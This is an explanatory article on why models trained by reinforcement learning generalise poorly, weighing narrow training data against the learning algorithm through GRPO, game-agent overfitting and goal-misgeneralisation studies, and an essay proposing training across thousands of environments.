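# Why models trained by reinforcement learning generalise poorly: narrow training data or the learning algorithm

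## What it means for a model trained by reinforcement learning to generalise

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program or a person scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have used it for backgammon, Go and robot control, and more recently for language models that solve mathematics problems, write software and operate websites. These models often do very well on the tasks they were trained on and much worse on different tasks. A model generalises to the extent that it also does well on tasks it was not trained on.

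DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average score of a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model remained weak at writing and at answering general questions, which the company attributed to a training stage that dealt only with reasoning tasks. That may be right, but other researchers suspect that the learning algorithm itself produces narrow skill and would do so even with a wider set of tasks.

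### Policies, environments and rollouts

An environment is a simulated or software setting, such as a video game or a mock web shop, with its own rules, observations, actions and scoring. A task is one problem inside it, such as "buy a red kettle for under £30". In games, a task is usually a level. At each step the model receives an observation and picks an action using a rule called the policy. In all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network that maps what the model has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the final score. The reward is the number the environment returns, often only at the end, as 1 for success or 0 for failure.

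For a language model, the observation is text and the action is text that the model writes, which may include a command. A mathematics question is a very short environment, with one question, one answer and a program that checks the answer. Agent tasks run over many turns. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, developers began with mathematics and coding, and office work is now a growing share of the tasks, such as navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets.

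### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers may then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The base model is the model just before reinforcement learning, whether or not it has had SFT.

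In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, rather than being given good answers to copy. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores came from human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now often use for reasoning and which needs no human feedback on tasks whose outcome a program can check. For R1-Zero, the program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer and ran code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally with the first, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the result inside the prescribed tags.

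The order of the stages varies. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand worked examples, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each in the same order.

### The training objective and GRPO

The objective of reinforcement learning is to make the expected reward over the training tasks as large as possible. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

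J(π) = 𝔼[R(τ)], where c ∼ D and τ ∼ π(· | c).

Here D is the set of training tasks, c is a task drawn at random from D, τ is the policy's rollout on c, and R(τ) is the total reward of that rollout. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the random choice of task and the randomness in the policy's actions.

The formula leaves out tasks outside D, so it rates two policies with the same average reward on D as equally good, even if one of them fails everywhere else. Whatever carries over to new tasks must therefore come from the variety within D, the way the network and the algorithm settle on one solution among many, or abilities that the base model already had. No method could generalise to every task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can easily construct collections of tasks in which success on new members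 is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Anyone who says that a model generalises poorly is therefore assuming that the training tasks held something useful for the new ones.

An objective says what to maximise and leaves open how. For language models a common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network next to the policy, usually of similar size. This network, the value function, estimates at each point of a rollout how much reward is still to come, and so gives a baseline against which to judge the actual result. It takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train accurately when the only score arrives at the last token. GRPO does without it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward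 of the group serves as the baseline. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ in a group of n, receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per question to train R1-Zero. If 8 of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1 and each wrong one about −1. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is almost 4, while the 15 failures get about −0.25 each. The update makes tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive for very large changes in a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

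Three properties of the formula matter for generalisation. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, so a task that the model always or never solves contributes no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, discussed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because it makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group vary less. In the usual version, all steps of a rollout share one advantage, so an agent that visits six useless web pages before finding the right one gets the same credit for visiting those pages as for finding the right one.

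### Three kinds of unfamiliar task

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least three different things. The least demanding is success on unseen tasks in the same environment. For example, an agent trained to buy some products in a web shop is tested on buying others there, with the same pages and commands. The new tasks may be harder or just different. Most work on games tests this kind of generalisation. In the Procgen suite, an agent typically trains on 200 generated levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range.

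A model generalises further when it can work in unseen environments of a similar kind. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has learned to book flights on Delta's website and must now use Frontier's. The goal is the same, but prices, seat selection and payment work differently. A model generalises furthest when it can work in a different domain, for instance in mathematics after training on shopping, where goals, tools and required knowledge all change.

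The labels in the literature do not match these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues complain that one study claims generalisability for moving objects in various rooms, another for doing so indoors and outdoors, and a third for web tasks that range from travel to shopping. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks and counted all its other benchmarks as "out-of-domain", including Chinese-language mathematics tests. Usage can vary even within a single paper. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) illustrate "in-domain" generalisation with a move from Amazon to eBay, which are two environments, but later define the term as unseen tasks in one environment. They are still right that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from the milder tests and is of little use for predicting results on the harder ones.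 A result therefore needs a statement of what differed between training and test, whether difficulty, content, interface or domain.

An environment is held-in if it was used in the reinforcement learning, and held-out otherwise. A held-out environment is not necessarily "unseen", because the base model's pretraining data may have included a good deal about it.

### Two measures

The generalisation gap is the average score on the training tasks minus the average score on unseen tasks. The transfer ratio is the average gain on held-out environments divided by the average gain on held-in ones. The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a model trains on 100 tasks in a web shop and is then tested in that shop and in two environments not used in training.

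| Test | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop, the 100 training tasks | 20% | 90% |
| Web shop, 100 new tasks | 20% | 80% |
| Calendar (held-out) | 40% | 43% |
| Train booking (held-out) | 20% | 27% |

Within the shop, the generalisation gap is 90 − 80 = 10 points, which seems fairly small. Scores in the held-out environments rose by 3 and 7 points, an average of 5, while the score on new shop tasks rose by 60, so the transfer ratio is 5/60, or about 0.08. The model learned to handle this shop rather well, but very little of that improvement carried over to the calendar or the trains.

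Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. A gap between different environments is even harder to interpret, since calendar tasks may be easier than shop tasks. The transfer ratio avoids this problem by comparing each environment's score with its own earlier score. But if the shop score had risen by only 30 points, the ratio would have doubled without any improvement elsewhere. The ratio is also meaningless when the held-in gain is close to zero, so the raw gains should be reported alongside it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report these gains for agents trained in five environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) introduces a related measure, the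 Transferability Index, and applies it to transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

### The two explanations

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a version of each explanation in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He was trying to explain why models that excel on hard tests can, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He said that reinforcement learning might make models "a little too single-minded", or that companies may design their training environments with the tests they want a new model to do well on in mind. Patel described the practical choice as one between building a wider range of environments and finding a method by which practice in one environment improves performance in another.

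According to the data-diversity explanation, models generalise poorly mainly because their training environments are too few, too similar or too simple, so today's algorithms would produce broad skill if developers used broader training data. According to the algorithmic explanation, the main cause is the objective, the exploration, the value estimates or the update rule, so models would still generalise poorly with better data.

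Narrow training data and the learning algorithm are hard to separate as causes in one case. A model learns from tasks, which people choose, and from rollouts, which the policy generates. If the policy tries the same approach every time, its experience is narrow however varied the tasks are. This is in one sense a shortage of data, but it counts as an algorithmic problem because poor exploration causes it.

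Researchers can test the data-diversity explanation by fixing the algorithm and varying the training data. If scores on unseen tasks improve as the training environments become more numerous or more varied, that supports the explanation. To test the algorithmic explanation, they fix the data, vary the algorithm, and check whether scores on unseen tasks change. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports both kinds of test, using a platform game called CoinRun. OpenAI trained nine agents with the same algorithm for 256 million steps each, eight on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply. Because every agent had the same amount of practice, the comparison isolated the effect of variety. OpenAI then kept the training set at 500 levels and tried several techniques to reduce overfitting, which is the tendency to rely on details specific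 to the training levels.

Changes of both kinds helped, so the two explanations may both be partly right. Adding randomness to the environment helped most at 500 levels, and this alters the model's experience at least as much as it alters the algorithm. Even if a better algorithm helps on 500 levels, the old one might still generalise well when trained on 50,000. To show that the algorithm itself limits generalisation, researchers would have to keep adding varied data until it stops helping, find that a substantial generalisation gap remains, and then close the gap by changing the algorithm.

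Ordinary product development rarely separates the effects of the training data from those of the learning algorithm. When DeepSeek fixed the weaknesses of R1-Zero, it added general-purpose data, rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a learned reward model in the same project. R1's improvement is therefore compatible with either narrow data or the learning algorithm having caused those weaknesses.

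### The base model as a third factor

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a policy that can already do a great deal, and that starting policy affects the result even when the environments and the algorithm stay the same. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory in which an agent carries out experiments through text commands. The model almost never succeeded, even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to fine-tune it on expert demonstrations first. This is unsurprising under GRPO, because every attempt in a group of 16 failures gets an advantage of zero.

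*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, among checkpoints from early in pretraining, those with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from related work that the same post-training objective can lead to different outcomes, depending on what pretraining has made available.

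The base model's effect on generalisation can't be attributed entirely to either the training data or the learning algorithm. Pretraining text is data, but adding more of it is a different remedy from adding more training environments. How much of the base model's ability survives reinforcement learning also depends partly on the update rule. A fair comparison of two datasets or two algorithms has to start both runs from the same checkpoint, and even then a different checkpoint might reverse the result.

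## How training on few environments produces overfitting

### From the objective to the failure

The training objective depends only on what a policy does in situations that come up during rollouts of the training tasks, so two policies that do equally well on those tasks score the same. A neural network produces an output for any input, so the policy also assigns probabilities to actions in every other situation, but those probabilities never affected the reward.

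Suppose a mock web shop always lists the cheapest product first, and every training task asks for the cheapest kettle or the cheapest lamp. An agent can earn full reward either by comparing prices or by buying the first product listed. Buying the first product takes fewer steps, so an agent that learns by trial and error will probably discover that strategy sooner. Once it works every time, learning more or less stops, because GRPO gets no signal from tasks that the model always solves. In a shop that sorts by popularity, the agent still buys the first product, even when another is cheaper.

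A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence of which rule an agent has learned. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes in which they had to collect some objects and avoid others. All the agents reached the highest possible reward on their training mazes, but their scores on new mazes varied drastically with the number of training mazes and the difficulty of the maze type. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on all types.

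Agents can overfit by memorising their training levels, by relying on irrelevant parts of the picture, by pursuing something that only coincided with the reward, or by depending on a convenient feature of the interface. The evidence for all but the last comes from games, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and is now dated. The networks were small, often with fewer than a million parameters, and started with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts with a great deal. But in a game, researchers could move a single coin and leave everything else unchanged, which is much harder to do with a language model and a website.

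### Memorised moves and layouts

The crudest kind of overfitting is memorising a sequence of actions without using the screen at all. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform with dozens of Atari games, was for years a standard test of reinforcement learning. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the platform was fully deterministic, meaning that each game started in the same state and the same button presses always had the same effect. A program could therefore get a high score by replaying a memorised sequence of presses. One such program, Brute, had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. The paper recommended "sticky actions", in which the platform sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that a fixed sequence soon no longer matches the state of the game.

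An agent that does look at the screen can still memorise, by recognising a level from its layout and recalling what worked there. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested whether small networks could do this despite the enormous number of different screens an agent sees in training. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability, and the signs stayed the same whenever the agent returned to that maze. At a probability of one half, a given type of object was as likely to be good as bad, so no rule about objects could work on new mazes, and the agent could score well in training only by remembering individual mazes.

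The agents memorised their training mazes. On small training sets they came close to the maximum reward, and even with 10,000 mazes of the hardest type they earned well above what an untrained agent would get. Random starting positions and sticky actions did not reliably prevent this, although added randomness helped more than any other technique in OpenAI's CoinRun experiments. The benefit of randomness probably depends on what kind of memorising is going on. Sticky actions mainly defeat an agent that repeats a fixed sequence of moves without using what it sees. An agent that has memorised the layout can see where an unintended move has left it and continue from there.

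An agent trained on few levels can perform poorly on a new one. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single level of a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The agents averaged 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the four other hand-made levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of the four they did worse than an agent choosing actions at random. Training on four levels instead of one raised the score on the fifth to only 1.91 out of 8.

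When every attempt uses a newly generated level, agents gain nothing by memorising levels, but they can still overfit to the kinds of level the generator produces. Justesen and colleagues trained agents to play a version of *Frogger* on generated levels that gradually became harder. The agents won 57% of new generated levels at the hardest setting but none of the five hand-made levels. One hand-made level had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced. Justesen and colleagues could not say exactly why the agents failed on the other four.

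### Irrelevant cues on the screen

An agent may also learn a rule that responds to the wrong part of the screen. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found this in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the character runs to the right and is rewarded for distance covered. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard. They also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character moves forwards. All of these features track progress through a familiar level but give no information about the obstacles in a new one.

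A saliency map is weak evidence by itself, because a network can be sensitive to something without needing it. So the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. When they then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10%. The timer was one of several misleading cues, and test reward remained far below 5,000 with the scoreboard covered.

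Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent overfits to features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They also constructed an example simple enough to solve analytically. Let s be the true state of the environment, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and let the best action be Ps for some fixed matrix P. Instead of s, the agent sees two encoded copies of it, W_c s and W_θ s. The encoding W_c is the same on every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each level θ, like a background that changes between levels. Both encodings can be undone exactly, because W_cᵀW_c = W_θᵀW_θ = I, where I is the identity matrix.

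After training on one level θ, the policy may take a share α of its decision from the stable copy and the rest from the changeable one:

action = αP W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps.

The action is perfect for every value of α, so the reward on this level is the same whatever α is. On a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)P W_θᵀW_θ′ s, because the policy still decodes with W_θᵀ, which is correct only for level θ. The action is therefore wrong unless α = 1.

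Training on more levels removes the bad solutions, because one set of weights has to decode all the changeable copies at once. In the default set-up, the state had 100 numbers and the changeable copy had 1,000. Counting the equations for these sizes, a calculation not in the paper, shows that a linear policy can in general still rely on the changeable copy after training on up to 10 levels. From 11 levels on, the only policy that is perfect in training ignores the changeable copy. The calculation shows why variety helps even when each level alone is just as misleading as before, though real games have no such clean threshold.

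The learning method also affects the outcome. In a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, does not remove the unwanted component when the weights start from random values. On the full problem, adding extra layers to the policy narrowed the generalisation gap, even though these layers did not let it represent any new rule. Song and colleagues also trained 16 network designs on the same 100 levels of CoinRun. Every design scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. With so few levels, many rules fit the training data, and the network's design influenced which one training found.

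### A goal that merely coincided with reward

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Because it is always at the far right, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward, however many levels the game generates.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version of the game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it were working for a different reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck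 or dies. Goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions, neither of them unusual. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute for the true goal must predict reward in training and stop doing so later.

Scores can hide overfitting. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.50%. A character running through a level will bump into many coins by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at staying alive. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right past it.

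Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to improve the result greatly, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper by a different team, reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. A little variety in the coin's position achieved what a huge number of levels had not. This is good evidence for a version of the data-diversity explanation in which the kind of variety matters more than the amount.

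A little variety in the training data isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese. The researchers had not expected this, and they left open which kinds of variety would be most useful.

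A wrong goal can also persist because it gives more frequent feedback than the right one. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect surplus keys before opening the last chest.

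Two further results bear on the role of the algorithm, PPO, which trained a value function as well as a policy for each agent. In CoinRun, the value function gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through and continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels and rewards.

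In the other experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake under the training reward. A different network or algorithm might have led the agent to choose the line, and it would then have appeared to generalise well. When the training data leave the goal ambiguous, an algorithm can learn the intended goal only if its built-in preferences happen to match what the developers wanted.

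### A convenience in the interface

Language-model agents can also overfit to the format in which an environment presents observations and accepts actions, since this differs between environments. BabyAI, for example, is a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". At each step it gives the agent a list of valid actions, which most environments do not do. An agent that can always pick from a list does not need to learn to work out which actions are possible.

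In a study of five environments, Xi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in WebShop, a mock online shop, fell from 28.59% to 10.25% after reinforcement learning in BabyAI. They suggest that the agent gradually came to depend on the list, became worse at reasoning over many steps, and then could not choose valid actions where no list was available.

This explanation is plausible because the list, like the timer in *Sonic*, is always present in training and absent elsewhere. But Xi and colleagues inferred it from the agents' behaviour and did not train an agent without the list. One of their results also casts doubt on it, since a 3-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI with the same list improved in WebShop, from 15.30% to 28.36%. Dependence on the list could still have harmed only the larger model, but something else would then have to explain why the two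 models differed.

Two Stanford students ran the missing experiment in 2026 as a course project. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI twice with GRPO, using the same tasks and settings. In one run they gave the model the list at every step, and in the other they gave it only some fixed examples of the action format at the start. They then tested both models in BabyAI and in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent has to find objects, heat or clean them, and put them away.

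| Test | Before training | Trained with the list | Trained without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, list shown | 27.3% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| BabyAI, list hidden | 18.8% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| ALFWorld | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Training with the list made almost no difference to how much the model depended on it. If training had created a dependence, hiding the list should have hurt that model much more than the one trained without it. Their scores fell by 4.8 and 4.2 points, and the untrained model lost more than either. The students also added a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld, in case the models were failing there because the familiar format was absent. The success rate stayed at 1.3%.

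The project is too small to settle the matter. Each condition had only one training run, and scores in BabyAI rose by only about 5 points on a sample of 50 games. Xi and colleagues had raised the score of the same 3-billion-parameter model by almost 25 points, from a much higher starting level. A model that learned so little from its training environment had little chance to become dependent on anything in it. The ALFWorld result is even less informative because 1.3% of 80 games is a single success, so scores there could hardly have fallen. The students also did not test the 7-billion-parameter model or WebShop, where the collapse had occurred.

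Their own explanation also goes further than their data. They conclude that the real obstacle is the narrow range of training tasks, and describe a trained model in ALFWorld that was supposed to heat an apple, found none in the fridge, picked up a potato and got stuck in a loop. They argue that BabyAI had taught it to act on the nearest plausible object. But the model did just as badly in ALFWorld before it trained in BabyAI, and the project never varied the range of tasks. This explanation is as plausible as the one about the action list, but it has been tested even less. To test the action-list explanation properly, someone would have to train the larger model with and without the list, over several runs and with gains as large as the original ones, and then compare the results in WebShop.

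## The argument that narrow training data is the main cause

The students blamed their agent's trouble with the apple on a narrow range of training tasks. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning in general, and proposes training each model in thousands of diverse environments instead of a few. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published the essay through their company, Mechanize, which builds such environments, so they stand to gain if developers believe them. This is a reason to check their numbers, but not to dismiss their argument. The head of at least one leading laboratory argues much the same thing.

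### The comparison with GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. After seeing only a few examples of a new task in its prompt, it could often do that task better than a model that someone had fine-tuned for it. Barnett and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to go through a similar change. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it on one narrow task.
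2. GPT-3 made much of that fine-tuning unnecessary, because training on a huge and varied body of text had given it abilities that were not tied to any one task.
3. Reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage. Developers train models on narrow tasks in a few specialised environments, and the resulting skills break down outside the situations that came up in training.
4. Therefore, training across thousands of diverse environments should produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

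The experiments with games support the third premise, at least for small networks. The step to the conclusion is an analogy that is weaker than it looks. According to the essay, developers were already pretraining on broad text before GPT-3. OpenAI mainly increased the scale, using a larger network and more text. GPT-3's success may therefore be better evidence for the benefits of scale than for those of variety.

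Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a better version of the comparison, using earlier models. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he recalled that GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of what he thought was fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, and the model started to generalise. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks. The variety of the data did change between GPT-1 and GPT-2, but Amodei described the older dataset as small as well as narrow, so this comparison does not separate variety from quantity either.

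In pretraining, the model learns from every token of every document, whereas in reinforcement learning with GRPO it learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Adding a thousand new environments that are all far too hard for the model would therefore make the training data more varied without teaching the model anything.

### How many tasks the plan would take

Barnett and colleagues measure the size of a training set by how long a person would need to do all the tasks in it. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, and they allow five minutes for each. The total is 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years of work without a break. They estimate that a person would need tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 learned from.

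Barnett and colleagues then ask how many tasks a developer would need to use as much computing for reinforcement learning as the largest models use in pretraining. They estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for R1's reinforcement learning, and they set the target at a thousand times that, 6 × 10²⁶. If each task uses as much computing as it did for R1, the developer needs a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of human work. They round this up to on the order of 10,000 years, which they compare with the total effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *GTA V*. They admit the estimate could change if developers repeat each task more or less often than DeepSeek did.

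The figure of 600,000 appears to be a mistake. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a number of about that size, but for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each prompt in a large collection and kept the correct ones, which left about 600,000 examples for the model to imitate. These are answers rather than problems, since one problem can supply several, and more than 200,000 of them deal with code, not mathematics.

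For reinforcement learning itself, DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, or 80,000 in all. It lists another 66,000 general prompts, for which a learned model of human preferences supplied the reward. DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero's training implies a higher count of about 208,000 different questions. It ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, a total of 332,800, and DeepSeek says that this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. Both counts are far below 600,000.

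| Basis of the count | Tasks | Human time at five minutes each | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 600,000 | 5.7 years | 5,700 years |
| R1-Zero's training steps | 208,000 | 2.0 years | 2,000 years |
| DeepSeek's list of reasoning tasks | 80,000 | 0.8 years | 760 years |

The correction supports the third premise, since DeepSeek's training set was even smaller than Barnett and colleagues thought. It also makes the plan look cheaper, by a factor of three to eight. But many of these tasks would probably take a person longer than five minutes. The mathematics problems reach the level of international Olympiads, and some of the coding tasks are real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the 80,000 tasks took an average of 37 or 38 minutes each, the total would again be 5.7 years.

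Developers were still using training sets of this size a year later. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes an openly released language model, reports about 200,000 prompts for a phase of reinforcement learning that covered science, code and agent tasks. The largest companies may well use far more.

A more serious problem is that the calculation estimates only how many tasks a developer needs to use up a certain amount of computing at DeepSeek's rate, not how well the resulting model would generalise. A developer could fill all 6,000 years with competition mathematics and have no reason to expect a model that can run an office. The claim that variety produces general ability rests entirely on the comparison with GPT-3.

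### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues themselves point out that the comparison also faces a practical difficulty. GPT-3 was trained on text that people had already written for their own purposes, and pretraining would never have worked if developers had needed to write that text by hand. Most environments for reinforcement learning do not exist yet, so someone has to build each one, along with a reliable way to score the model's performance.

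Their solution is "replication training", in which a model learns by copying existing software, which, like text, is plentiful on the internet. Each task includes a working program and its detailed specification, and the model has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. For example, it might get the specification of an obscure encryption tool and have to reproduce the tool from scratch. A grader can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small command-line tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

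They also expect these tasks to train habits that current models lack. To copy a program of 10,000 lines, a model has to follow long instructions precisely, notice and recover from its earlier mistakes, and keep working on a task that would take a person weeks. If the tests are good, a program that only looks right gets no reward.

However, Barnett and colleagues expect good tests to take a lot of engineering. If the tests miss some of the original program's behaviour, the model gets full reward for a copy that leaves it out. They also admit that exact copying is a somewhat artificial task. Companies do it when they rewrite an old system or move a program to a new platform, but most software engineers rarely do.

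The last limit they mention matters most for the argument. They doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because a model that can complete complex software projects from precise specifications may still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. If so, replication training would not provide the kind of variety that the comparison with GPT-3 requires. For instance, a hundred thousand copied programs would differ in many ways, but every task would still come with a detailed specification, so the model would get no practice at finding out what a client wants. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun stayed at the far right however many levels the game generated.

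### More tasks and more environments

Barnett and colleagues count tasks but draw a conclusion about environments. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish tasks from environments and state the argument mathematically. They define an environment by its rules: which actions are available, how the situation changes after each action, what the agent observes, and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success without changing the rules. A developer can therefore expand the training data by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or adding environments with different rules.

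The rules have to differ in ways an agent could detect. If two mock web shops run on different code but respond in the same way to everything an agent might do, no agent could tell them apart, so the second shop adds nothing. Zhang, Kong and colleagues compare the sequences of observations, actions and feedback that a policy produces in two environments. They measure the difference between the environments using the policy whose sequences differ most.

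Let V(E) be an agent's average score on the tasks of environment E. A developer who keeps adding tasks in a single environment E₀ is trying to maximise

V(E₀),

while a developer who keeps adding environments is trying to maximise

𝔼[V(E)], where E ∼ p(E)

and p(E) is the range of environments from which the developer draws. To describe how far an agent's performance depends on being in E₀, Zhang, Kong and colleagues use the average absolute difference

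Δ = 𝔼[ |V(E) − V(E₀)| ].

Without the absolute value, a score 30 points higher in one environment would cancel out a score 30 points lower in another. The following invented example has two policies and three equally likely environments, with the web shop as E₀.

| | Web shop | Calendar | Train booking | Average | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Policy B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

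Training on more shop tasks favours policy A, however many the developer adds, whereas training across all three environments favours policy B. A very large training set can therefore still be narrow if it covers few environments. On this definition, replication training mostly adds tasks rather than environments. If the model always works with the same editor, the same command line and the same kind of test, then 100,000 programs to copy are 100,000 tasks in one environment. The copied programs could later serve as new environments, as Patel has pointed out for clones of common office applications.

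The formula does not show that training on many environments leads to good results in new ones. The developer's range p(E) is limited, and the second objective does not measure performance outside it, just as the ordinary training objective does not measure performance on tasks outside the training set. With a fixed list of environments, a large enough network could also learn each one separately, as small networks did when they memorised thousands of mazes. Experiments are needed to find out how many environments it takes before a general strategy becomes easier to learn than a thousand specialised ones. Δ also counts differences in difficulty between environments as a failure to adapt.

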